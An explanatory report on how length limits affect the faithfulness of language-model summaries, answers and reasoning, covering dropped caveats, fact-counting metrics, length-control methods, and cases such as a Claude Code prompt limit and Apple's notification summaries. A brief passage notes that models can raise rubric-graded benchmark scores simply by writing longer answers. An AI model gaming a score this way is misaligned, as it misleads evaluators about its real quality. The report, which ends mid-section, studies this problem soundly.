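# How length limits and pressure for brevity affect the faithfulness of what language models write

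## What does it mean for a short text to be faithful?

Faithfulness is agreement between a text and its source, and the worry is that shortening a text makes it less faithful. Language models are programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People use them to summarise documents, answer questions and work through problems, often wanting less text than the model would otherwise write. A user may ask for fifty words, a developer may cap the output, or a company may train its model with a penalty on long answers. Software may also replace the long history of an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) with a summary so that the agent can keep working.

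The reasons for wanting less text are mostly practical. OpenAI tells developers that they pay by the token, that short responses come back sooner, and that a limit keeps out verbose material nobody needs. Its *Latency optimization* guide roughly estimates that halving the output may halve the wait, while halving the prompt may save only 1–5%. Shorter texts may also reach more people. The abstract of a clinical trial will probably get many more readers than the full report, according to *Writing up your clinical trial report for a scientific journal*, and a caveat deep in the report helps only those who read that far. A longer text also contains more claims, any of which can be wrong, so it is not better by default.

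### Summaries, answers from memory, and reasoning

The clearest case is source-grounded text, meaning a summary, rewrite or answer that must be based on a supplied document. A reader can check whether the text is faithful by comparing it with that document.

When a model answers a closed-book question, such as which drugs lower the risk of stroke, it has no such document and relies on what it learned in training. The test is then whether the answer is true, so "accurate" is a better word than "faithful". Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) separated the two ideas in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One of their examples was a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. A model's summary dated the election to 2016, which was factual but not faithful, because the date was correct but appeared nowhere in the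 article. The same summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which was neither factual nor faithful. A summary can also be faithful without being factual if it accurately repeats an article's mistake.

Reasoning text is the working that many current models write before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, developers cannot see this text through the company's programming interface but still pay for it, which gives them a motive to trim it. Researchers use "faithful" in a different sense for reasoning text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. The written steps have to contain the information that the answer needs, and the model has to use them. If a model goes straight from the question to the answer and writes plausible steps alongside, its reasoning is unfaithful even if every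 step is true.

Trimming the reasoning steps can therefore damage the final answer, the record of how the model reached it, or neither. *SmartThinker* (2026) reports that accuracy typically rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer. Findings about shorter reasoning can't be assumed to apply to other kinds of short text. If a model solves equations just as well with half the working, that is no evidence that its fifty-word summaries keep their caveats.

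### How a short text can depart from its source

For source-grounded text the full definition has two parts. A faithful text adds and distorts nothing, and it leaves out nothing that changes what the rest means. An invented trial result makes this easier to see:

> In a randomised trial at hospitals in Norway and Denmark, the drug reduced second strokes in adults. Within a year, 8% of those taking it had another stroke, compared with 12% of those taking a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial early, so the true benefit may be smaller.

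The main result is that patients taking the drug had fewer second strokes, and the two percentages show by how much. Much of the rest consists of qualifiers, which are caveats, conditions, comparisons and limits of scope that tell a reader how to interpret a claim. For example, the patients had all had a stroke already, the comparison group took a placebo, and the trial ended early. The word "may" is a hedge, a word or phrase that makes a claim less certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, include "could", "suggest" and "appear" among the words that have a similar effect.

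A model can get this result wrong by adding something the source doesn't support. "The drug halved second strokes" misstates the source's numbers, since a fall from 12% to 8% is a reduction of one third. "The drug, a blood thinner, reduced second strokes" adds a detail that isn't in the source. Maynez and colleagues call the misused number an intrinsic hallucination and the added detail an extrinsic one. Paraphrase and fair inference are neither, so "a Scandinavian trial" would be fine. Maynez and colleagues would also accept an added fact, like the 2016 date, if it was true and made the summary better. A stricter rule that counts any addition against faithfulness is safer for someone who has only the short text and cannot tell whether an addition is true.

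A rewrite meant to preserve a claim's meaning can also make the claim sound more or less certain, which Belem and colleagues call certainty distortion. In their radiology example, a report offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an X-ray finding, and the model's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease. Humans do this too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked clinicians' notes against transcripts of the consultations and found that "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. A rewrite can also make a claim too weak. "The drug may reduce second strokes" is weaker than the invented result, where only the size of the benefit is in doubt.

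A summary can change a claim's scope with or without changing its strength. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for three such changes: findings about specific or counted groups became claims about whole categories, past-tense results became present-tense statements, and descriptions became advice. "The drug prevents strokes" drops the group and shifts the tense. "Stroke survivors should take the drug" is advice that the investigators never gave. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that such broad statements are sometimes well supported, but they reasonably argue that a person who asks for a summary should get the source's conclusion rather than a broader one.

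Finally, a text can mislead without saying anything false if it leaves out a qualifier. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied programs that summarise news articles by copying passages unchanged. Copying rules out invented names and facts inside a passage, but the choice of passages could still mislead readers. Two annotators flagged one summary because readers might conclude that some football players and professional wrestlers had won a contest and eaten 13 pounds of steak. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that a missing decision, quantity or condition leaves no words in the summary to check. Researchers therefore need to measure coverage (how much of the source survives) as well as precision (how much of the short text is right).

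### When leaving something out misleads

An omission is a fact in the source that the short text leaves out. Omissions are not wrong in themselves, since a summary without any would be a copy. Fox and colleagues, who study software that drafts doctors' notes, accept that a concise note can legitimately leave out parts of the consultation. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a work on misinformation, places omissions on a range from harmless summarising to deliberate manipulation, depending on the context.

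Researchers set different standards for faithfulness. Under the guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a summary sentence is factually consistent even if it omits some or all of the specific details, as long as it keeps the original meaning. The stricter rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) requires a claim to keep both its meaning and its "epistemic strength", but lets it omit peripheral details such as institution names. The 2025 guidelines are poorly suited to studying what brevity removes because they judge one sentence at a time, so a summary could lose a caveat that stood in a separate sentence and still pass.

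American securities law offers a more useful test. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), investors had sued a company whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil. The company's public offering documents did not discuss a coming international cap on sulphur in ships' fuel. The Court held unanimously that silence alone did not break the rule in question, which covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes while "omitting critical qualifying information". A judge therefore has to start with what the company did say and ask whether the missing fact was necessary to stop those statements from misleading. SCOTUSblog quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents nothing is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

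Someone who asks for a summary expects the main points, so a summary that omits the main finding is a bad one. It is unfaithful only if what remains misleads the reader about the source.

The table shows the results of applying the test to three shortened accounts of the invented trial. The compression ratio is the length of the shortened text divided by the length of the source, so a smaller ratio means more compression.

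| Shortened text | Words (ratio) | What has gone | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among adults with a previous stroke, 8% on the drug had another within a year, against 12% on placebo; the trial stopped early, so the true benefit may be smaller. | 30 (0.57) | The countries; the random assignment | Yes, with one reservation |
| The drug cut second strokes within a year from 12% to 8% in a trial. | 15 (0.28) | Also the placebo group, the early stop and the hedge | No: the numbers stand without their warning |
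| Drug reduces the risk of stroke. | 6 (0.11) | Also both numbers, the time span, the trial and the condition on who took part | No: the claim now seems to cover everybody |

The fifteen-word version gives two exact percentages, and a reader has no reason to suspect that they may make the drug look better than it is. Because the version doesn't mention the placebo group, the reader might even think the percentages describe the same patients before and after treatment. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* that summaries of company reports, at about 4% of the original length, could be factually correct and still change an investment decision.

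The length did not force these failures. Fifteen words are enough for "Drug reduced second strokes (8% versus placebo's 12%), but early stopping may exaggerate the benefit." Even a six-word version can be reasonably faithful: "Drug reduced second strokes in trial." It keeps the past tense and the condition, because only people who have had a stroke can have a second one. It drops the warning that the benefit may be exaggerated, but it also drops the size of the benefit. A strict reader might still want the early stop mentioned. As a working rule, though, a writer short of space can drop a qualifier together with the claim it qualifies, while dropping the qualifier alone can mislead readers.

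Deciding which facts are critical takes judgement, and models don't judge importance the same way by default. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the same details by importance, the grades agreed barely more than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric for critical, supporting and peripheral facts, another pair of models reached 0.66 on a different and larger set. Two clinicians who graded separate batches under the rubric matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. The line between a harmless omission and a misleading one is therefore fuzzy, but people can roughly agree on where it lies if someone defines it in writing first.

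Medicine has done that for trials. In *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) list what even the abstract of a randomised trial should contain, including who could take part, how the investigators assigned the treatments, the result in each group, the precision of the estimated effect, and important harms. The reservation about the thirty-word version comes from a conflict between this list and the rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, which treats methodology as peripheral and so allows a summary to omit the random assignment. For a trial, the CONSORT list seems right to include it, since random assignment is much of the reason to attribute the result to the drug rather than to some difference between the patients.

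Hopewell and colleagues also warn that an abstract that omits important harms could seriously mislead readers. The invented result doesn't mention harms, but a shortened version that also leaves them out can still be faithful, because faithfulness is agreement with the source, including its gaps. According to *Writing up your clinical trial report for a scientific journal*, the whole CONSORT list fits in 250–300 words, so the 53-word result was already missing part of it before any model shortened it.

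Experiments can measure how often models write the misleading fifteen words rather than the faithful ones, which facts they drop first, and how much of the unfaithfulness comes from length rather than from rewriting. They can also test how brevity affects closed-book answers and reasoning, and whether better prompts, checks or training can keep the qualifiers in.

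## How can texts of different lengths be compared for faithfulness?

The usual method is to count facts. *FActScore* (2023), a method for scoring long answers, takes as its unit the atomic fact, a short statement that carries one piece of information. "The drug reduced second strokes in adults" contains at least two, since it gives both the effect and the age group. A grader, which is now usually another language model, splits a text into atomic facts and checks each one against the source. Two shares then describe the text:

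> precision = facts in the short text that the source supports ÷ all facts in the short text
>
> coverage = source facts that the short text conveys ÷ all facts in the source

Suppose a source contains 20 facts. A short summary repeats five of them correctly and makes no other claims, so its precision is 5/5 (100%) and its coverage is 5/20 (25%). A longer summary repeats 18 of the facts correctly and adds two false claims. Its precision is 18/20 (90%) because 18 of its 20 claims are correct, and its coverage is also 18/20 (90%) because it includes 18 of the source's 20 facts.

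The brief summary scores higher on precision alone, and a summary with a single correct fact would score just as well. *FActScore* warns that a model may score higher if it writes fewer facts or often declines to answer. Precision still matters most to a reader who would be harmed by one false statement, but it doesn't measure how much of the source the summary leaves out.

Researchers often combine the two shares in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The brief summary gets 40% and the longer one 90%. Closed-book answers are harder to score this way because there is no source whose facts a grader could count. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used a fixed target of about 20 correct facts, the median number of claims in an earlier pool of answers. An answer with ten correct facts then has a coverage of about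 one half, and facts beyond the target don't raise coverage further. The target is somewhat arbitrary, yet when Amatya and colleagues compared five ways of training models to be more factual, changing the target, the judge or the evidence moved the scores more than any training method did.

In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) instead built a list of expected facts for each question from documents they retrieved. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about eight claims for every expected fact and GPT-4o mini wrote about five. Gemini covered only slightly more of the expected facts (44.4% against 42.6%), and the evidence supported a smaller share of its claims (28.6% against 38.6%).

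Longer texts don't always have lower precision, though, because padding can be accurate. *Core* (2024) suggests that a model may score well by stating obvious facts or repeating itself. Irrelevant facts can also raise precision. When Amatya and colleagues stopped counting claims unrelated to the question, precision fell by 4–15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers.

Precision can also fall when a model honestly admits that it lacks information. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a common scoring tool called RAGAS treated "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. It gave all 20 responses in one test less than full marks, including five that a human reader had judged clean. An answer with five supported facts and one such admission would score 5/6. Deleting the admission would raise the score to 5/5, which wrongly rewards a model under pressure to be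 brief for leaving it out.

### Fewer words leave fewer chances for error

Some studies ask a judge whether a whole summary is faithful instead of counting errors. A longer summary is then more likely to fail, even if the error rate per fact is the same. For example, if each fact independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a summary with five facts has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 20 facts has about a 33% chance.

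Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, used this kind of verdict. Six models summarised 100 Arabic articles with no length limit, and five of the six did so again with a limit of 50 words. Five models judged the summaries, and the average share they marked unfaithful fell from 7.20% without the limit to 5.04% with it. All five models that wrote under both conditions improved. Llama-70B's share, for example, fell from 9.0% to 5.6%. Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter summary has less room for errors, but they argue that this doesn't fully explain the improvement.

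Part of the paper's argument rests on a misreading of its own tables. It claims that one model, Jais-70B, became less faithful under the limit, with its share of unfaithful summaries rising from 15.67% to 18.2%, but these figures are the shares of summaries that Jais-70B marked unfaithful when it was acting as a judge. Of the summaries it wrote without the limit, 6.8% were marked unfaithful, and it wrote none with the limit.

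The tables also weaken the main result, because the whole improvement comes from one judge. For the five models that wrote both kinds of summary, the judge Llama-70B marked 13.4% of summaries unfaithful without the length limit and 2.2% with it. The other four judges averaged 5.75% in both cases. Llama-70B may have detected faults that the others missed, or it may be harsher on long texts, and the study doesn't provide a way to tell which.

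Coverage scores also depend on the grader. Alotaibi and colleagues had models list the facts in each article, and GPT-4o found 22 on average while Gemma-27B found 14. When six models then graded the same writers' summaries, average coverage ranged from 14% with GPT-4o as the judge to 80% with ALLaM, a model that specialises in Arabic. A coverage score therefore means little on its own, and texts can only be safely compared if the same grader scored them against the same list of facts.

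### Taking length out of the score

Differences in length can affect comparisons that aren't about length. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared two systems that answer questions about research papers. One wrote 385 words per answer, and the other wrote 740, with about twice as many claims. The study lists length as an uncontrolled confound because a longer answer has more room to earn credit for structure and for connecting papers.

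One remedy is to adjust the scores afterwards. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, did this for a system in which a model answers questions using passages retrieved from a collection of documents. The model answered each of 50 questions three times from the same passages, with only the length instruction changed. A judge then calculated the share of claims in each answer that the passages supported, which is equivalent to precision.

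| Instruction | Average length (tokens) | Precision | Precision after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Answer from the passages (no length given) | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Answer in detail with supporting facts | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

One-sentence answers beat detailed ones by 0.18 before the adjustment and lost to them by 0.11 after it. The adjustment works like this:

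1. Take all 150 answers and fit a straight line that predicts precision from the logarithm of length. Here the line sloped downwards.
2. Use the line to predict a precision for each answer from its length alone. Working back from the published averages, the predictions came to about 0.89 for the one-sentence answers and 0.60 for the detailed ones.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. The one-sentence answers were about 0.06 below the line and the detailed answers about 0.05 above it.
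4. Add the overall average (0.78) back, so that the results look like ordinary scores again.

The adjusted 0.824 means that the detailed answers did better than the line predicts for answers of that length. It is not the share of their claims that the passages supported, which was 64%.

Levy and colleagues conclude that concise answers did better because they had fewer claims to verify. That would explain a difference in whole-text verdicts, but not in precision, which is the share of claims that are supported. If every claim had the same chance of support, an answer with three claims and an answer with twenty would have the same precision on average. The additional claims in detailed answers must therefore have been supported less often than the rest. Levy and colleagues' breakdown by question type also suggests this. Precision for detailed answers was especially low (0.539) on questions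 whose answer is a short phrase in the passage, where a model asked for detail can add little except elaboration.

The adjustment also can't separate the effect of length from that of the instruction, because the instruction set the length. Longer answers had about the same precision as shorter ones among the one-sentence answers (a correlation of −0.06) and among the answers with no length instruction. Precision clearly fell with length only among the detailed answers (−0.46). The line therefore partly reflects the gap between the detailed answers and the others, which the experiment was meant to measure, and subtracting it may remove some of the instruction's real effect.

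Another comparison by Levy and colleagues suggests that the purpose of the extra words matters. They tested a one-sentence instruction against an instruction to cite a passage for each claim and state when the passages were insufficient. This time the longer answers scored higher without any adjustment, 0.774 against 0.613.

The unadjusted scores are more useful to a user deciding whether to ask for a one-sentence answer, since the user will read the answer at its actual length. The adjusted scores suit a researcher who wants to know whether one system beats another for reasons other than brevity. Neither set of scores measures coverage, so a one-sentence answer isn't penalized for what it omits.

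A cruder remedy is to cut every answer at the same point. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a contest in which the judge read only the first 300 words of each answer, to save money. This stops a system from earning credit by writing past the cutoff, but a caveat that comes after it may count as missing.

### Plotting quality against length

Researchers can also vary the length and plot how the score changes, instead of removing length from the score. The idea comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory on how much quality a compressed file must lose (the distortion) at a given size (the rate). *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) points out that people read a summary itself, whereas a computer unpacks a compressed file before anyone looks at it, so only the unpacked version has to resemble the original.

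*Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) describes a practical method, which is to write a set of questions that the document answers, produce summaries of several lengths, and plot the share of questions each summary leaves unanswered against the summary's length. A good summariser's curve falls steeply at first, because even its short summaries include the most informative content, and then flattens.

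*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this to English passages of about 5,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 broke each passage into statements, arranged from general to detailed, and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. The models being tested wrote summaries of increasing length, and GPT-4.1 mini tried to answer the questions from each summary.

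Larger models generally made better use of extra words. GPT-5 nano and GPT-4.1 mini roughly matched them in summaries of under 300 words, but beyond about 500 words the smaller models gained little or nothing. At some lengths, GPT-4.1 mini's longer summaries even supported fewer correct answers. Gong and colleagues suggest that inconsistent or invented statements may have caused errors by the model answering the questions. They also found that smaller models tended to fall short of the longer target lengths, so the requested length is a poor guide to a summary's actual length.

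A curve like this would have shown that the ranking of two models can depend on the word limit, which a single comparison cannot show. But an invented statement lowers the score only if a question touches on it, and some correct answers to multiple-choice questions will be lucky guesses.

Gong and colleagues define the benchmark for a perfect summariser as the smallest number of words that answers a given number of questions. If a source makes four points that take 4, 6, 10 and 20 words to state, with one question about each, the shortest way to answer three questions is to keep the three shortest points, at 20 words in total. The longest point is always dropped first, which puts a claim with its conditions attached at a disadvantage because it is longer than the bare claim.

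Comparing only two lengths is riskier. For example, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, asked five models to summarise groups of related documents in under 100 words. A judge gave the summaries poor scores, so the researchers tried a prompt without the cap. The top score fell further, from 6.69 to 5.80 out of 10 on government reports and bills, and from 6.82 to 5.76 on financial documents.

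This does not show that more room makes summaries worse. The capped prompt asked for the main topic, purpose and key details, while the uncapped one asked for a summary that a service agent could use without reading the full document. As Fahimi and colleagues say, the test changed length and framing together, so it cannot separate their effects. The scores also come from whichever model did best under each prompt, and the best model under the cap was the one that most often exceeded it. When Fahimi and colleagues inspected 30 low-scoring summaries written under the cap, they found that the judge often mistook omission for fabrication, penalising correct general statements because the much longer reference text gave more detail.

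A cleaner experiment would test both framings with and without the length cap, record the length of each summary, and score invented facts separately from missing ones.

### When one fact matters more than the rest

Plain precision and coverage give every fact the same weight. Suppose a source contains 20 facts, including that the investigators stopped the trial early and that some of the hospitals were in Denmark. A summary that leaves out either of these and keeps the other 19 facts has 100% precision and 95% coverage, although only the early stop affects how much a reader should trust the result. In Lee and colleagues' study, factually correct summaries changed investment decisions, which shows that such differences can matter in practice.

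One fix is to weight the facts by importance. Jafari and colleagues have a model rate each expected fact from 1 to 5 on how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic, and combine the two ratings into an importance score. Weighted coverage is the total importance of the facts conveyed divided by the total importance of all the expected facts. If the early stop counts for five and every other fact for one, leaving out the early stop reduces coverage to 19/24 (79%), while leaving out Denmark reduces it to 23/24 (96%). *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights precision similarly, so an error about a central fact lowers the score more.

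Weights help only if the grader recognises which facts are decisive, and a caveat can easily look like a detail. Fahimi and colleagues give the example of a Windows settings page which explains that denying camera access blocks most apps but does not block Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in feature. Their grader labelled the exception a supporting detail. One of their scores actively discourages such details:

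> score = (main facts kept ÷ main facts in the source) × (1 − supporting facts kept ÷ supporting facts in the source)

The page had four main facts and three supporting ones. A summary that kept two main facts and one supporting fact, the exception, scored 2/4 × 2/3, or 0.33. Leaving out the exception would have raised the score to 0.50, but a reader might then have believed that the setting turned the camera off for everything. Fahimi and colleagues advise against relying on this score alone for texts such as clinical trial protocols, where the details are worth keeping.

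Even a score with well-chosen weights counts each fact separately, but a caveat such as the early stop is needed only if the summary keeps the claim it qualifies. A better measure would check whether each claim the summary keeps still has the qualifiers it had in the source.

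## How are models made to write less, and do they keep to the limit?

Most ways of getting shorter text from a model involve telling it about the limit before it starts writing. A user can ask for fifty words or three sentences. A company can put a standing instruction in its product's system prompt, the text that the model receives before every conversation. Some models also have a verbosity setting, which lets a developer ask for more or less text without giving a number. A hard cut-off instead stops the output after a set number of tokens, even if the text is unfinished.

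Some benchmarks now deduct points for long answers, which gives developers another reason to make their models write less, for example by penalizing length during training.

### How much of an answer is surplus?

Shortening an answer does no harm if the removed text was useless. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured useless text with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. For each prompt they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient, and then counted how many more characters each model used:

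> excess = length of the model's answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer (or zero if the model's answer is shorter)

For example, the question "Who wrote 1984?" needs only the 13 characters of "George Orwell". The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25 characters, so its excess is 12.

The prompts are 126 simple factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 messages too vague to answer, such as "help" or a row of emoticons. The ideal reply to most of the vague messages is a brief request for clarification. Borisov and colleagues took a model's median excess for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians.

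GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the least wordy of the 76 models tested, averaging 23 extra characters. GPT-5.2 came ninth with 87, mainly because it wrote a median of 190 extra characters in reply to vague messages. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21).

A limit could therefore remove text from some answers without making them worse. When Borisov and colleagues asked for the largest planet in the solar system, three of the four models whose replies they show added facts such as Jupiter's diameter. But YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a wrong one-word answer would get a perfect score. It also counts every caveat as excess. That is fair for a question about Jupiter, but it doesn't show how much of a clinical trial summary is surplus, since one sentence there may qualify another.

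### Cutting an answer off or planning a short one

A language model writes from beginning to end, so software that stops it early can only remove the end. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, including a stop token that ends the answer. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) used software that raised the stop token's score as the answer grew longer. When a user asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for five examples, the answer broke off after 390 tokens, in the middle of a sentence in the third example.

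They then added two safeguards. They told the model to give a complete answer in about 200 words, and they let the software end the answer only after a complete sentence or a finished block, such as a piece of code. The model then gave all five examples in 421 tokens, compared with 618 when it had no limit. This was only 31 tokens more than the broken answer, because the instruction gave the limit from the start and the model could make each example shorter.

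Alyosify and colleagues repeated the comparison with 330 questions and three small models, which gave 990 answers for each method. Another model, Phi-4, scored the answers out of 10.

| Method | Tokens saved | Answers cut off | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length control | – | 5.7% | 8.42 |
| Instruction only | 45.3% | 0.6% | 8.07 |
| Early stopping only | 32.6% | 59.3% | 7.51 |
| Instruction, early stopping and completeness rule | 47.6% | 0.0% | 8.04 |

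The instruction alone saved almost as many tokens as the full method and scored about the same. (A few answers without length control were cut off too, because the experiment had an overall cap of 1,024 tokens.) When the researchers shortened the answers without length control to match the full method's savings, those answers scored only 6.46, or 6.82 after being trimmed back to the last complete sentence.

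The planned answers scored higher than the truncated ones, even though they kept about 37% of the content of the unrestricted answers, compared with 58% for the truncated ones. A truncated answer keeps only its beginning, word for word, while a model that plans a short answer can drop or condense material anywhere.

An answer that ends cleanly can still leave something out. Phi-4 flagged 22.9% of the full method's answers as lacking something the user had requested, compared with 12.6% of the unrestricted answers. These figures are rough, because Phi-4 flagged missing parts too often and agreed only weakly with a human reader on which answers had them (a kappa of 0.26).

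Cutting off source-grounded text at the end of a sentence can be worse than cutting it off mid-sentence, because a broken sentence shows the reader that something is missing. If software cut off the invented trial result in the first section after its second sentence, the reader would see the two percentages without the warning about the trial's early stop, and the text would look finished.

### Hitting the requested length

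*Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (Retkowski and Waibel, 2025) tested how well Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, follows length instructions when summarising about 19,000 video transcripts. The model was good at keeping to a requested number of sentences, fairly good at keeping to low word limits, and poor at following almost every other length request.

| Requested length | Average length | Share on target |
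|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 1.01 sentences | 99.2% |
| 8 sentences | 7.88 sentences | 84.6% |
| 50 words | 49.6 words | 79.7% |
| 200 words | 169.8 words | 26.8% |
| 50 tokens | 136.4 tokens | 0.8% |
| 150 characters | 269 characters | 7.0% |

An output is "on target" if it has exactly the requested number of sentences or, for other units, falls within a set tolerance. The model tended to write too little when the target was above about 125 words. Gong and colleagues similarly found that smaller models fell short of longer targets.

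Vague requests for brevity had a modest effect. Summaries averaged 162 words with no length instruction, 127 words (about a fifth fewer) when the prompt asked for a "short" one, and 136 when it asked for a "brief" one. Lengths varied widely within each group.

Software can correct much of this because, unlike the model, it can count words exactly. Retkowski and Waibel's best method for word limits sent a summary that missed its target back to the model, which wrote several revised drafts. The software kept the draft closest to the target and, if it was still too far off, sent it back for another round. This raised the share of 200-word summaries on target from 26.8% to 87.8%. GPT-4o rated summaries from simpler methods, which used only multiple drafts or only revision, about as highly as ordinary ones. But Retkowski and Waibel didn't test faithfulness, and the software chose between drafts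 purely on length, so it could pick a draft that had lost a caveat over one that had kept it.

Retkowski and Waibel saw broadly similar behavior in other models, but the evidence about the newest ones is weaker. Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, asked nine more recent models for explanations of exactly 35 words and reports that they missed that length by the most with medium-length prompts. However, the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which models it tested and how well they did.

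A model can also obey a limit on the number of sentences by making each sentence longer. Llama's sentences averaged 50.3 words in one-sentence summaries, 22.0 in eight-sentence summaries, and 23.4 in summaries with no length instruction. Bullet points were also longer when there were fewer of them, averaging 51.6 words in lists of three and 27.7 in lists of eight.

The sentence limit still shortened the text, but not in proportion to the number of sentences. Going from eight sentences to one cut the average summary from 173.5 words to 50.5, so an eighth of the sentences held nearly a third of the words. When asked for one sentence, the model wrote about as much as when asked for fifty words, which it usually spread over two or three sentences.

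Retkowski and Waibel conclude that the model packs more content into each sentence instead of simplifying. That is plausible, but they counted words rather than facts. A fifty-word sentence has room for a caveat, but their word counts can't show whether the model included one.

### Limits that companies set for all their users

A user who asks for fifty words knows that the answer will leave things out. But users may not know about a limit in a system prompt, and even the company that wrote the prompt may not notice how the limit affects the answers.

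In April 2026, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote more than the previous model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the extra text made the model smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. One of the company's responses was to add a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent repeatedly writes some text, calls a tool (to edit a file or run a test, for example) and reads the result. The new line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words, and it limited final replies to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

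Anthropic tested the new system prompt line internally for several weeks and found no regressions, so it released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating complaints that Claude's work had become worse, its engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the new line on 20 April.

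Many of the complaints had nothing to do with length. On 4 March Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, then reversed the change on 7 April. A bug introduced on 26 March kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. Both problems ended before the length limit began, so the evidence against the limit is the 3% drop, not the complaints from March. Anthropic also says the limit did damage in combination with other prompt changes, which it doesn't describe.

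The case suggests that a limit on what an agent writes can make its work worse, and that weeks of testing can miss the effect. Its work may suffer because the agent uses the text between tool calls as working notes, which a 25-word limit would shorten. Anthropic doesn't say which of the two limits was responsible, name the evaluation or give a margin of error.

The 3% also measures coding quality, not faithfulness. An agent's final reply is a kind of summary of its work, and a faithful one would mention a failed test or an unfinished step. Anthropic's account doesn't cover whether the 100-word replies left such things out more often. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to gradually introduce any changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

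Apple had more public trouble with much shorter texts. Its iPhones used a language model to condense notifications from news apps to about the length of a headline. In December 2024 one of these alerts, shown under the BBC's logo, falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Another, sent before the world darts final, announced that Luke Littler had won it, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

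The BBC complained in December, and Apple first responded in January 2025, promising to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. After more criticism, Apple switched them off for all news and entertainment apps later that month, the BBC reported in *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

These cases can't show that the length limit caused the errors. The software developer Willison (2024) relays an example in which a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, became "Netanyahu arrested". "Netanyahu arrest warrant" would have been true and only one word longer. Dropping words from a headline doesn't normally produce an invention like the false report about Mangione. As Willison understands it, a small model running on the phone wrote the summaries, so the model's limited ability may have mattered as much as the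 lack of space.

Apple brought the news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* reported that they came with a red warning that "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines". The finished version also included the feature, although 9to5Mac noted that Apple had said little about what it had changed.

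### Scores that deduct for length

Benchmarks used to give developers a reason to make models write more. OpenAI's HealthBench tests how well models answer health questions, and a newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers questions that clinicians might ask. A grader checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. A longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria, so a model can raise its score by writing more.

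OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a document about the testing of that model, therefore introduced a deduction. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, measured how their scores rose with length, and used the result to set a rate for each version of the benchmark:

> adjusted score = raw score − rate × (average length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

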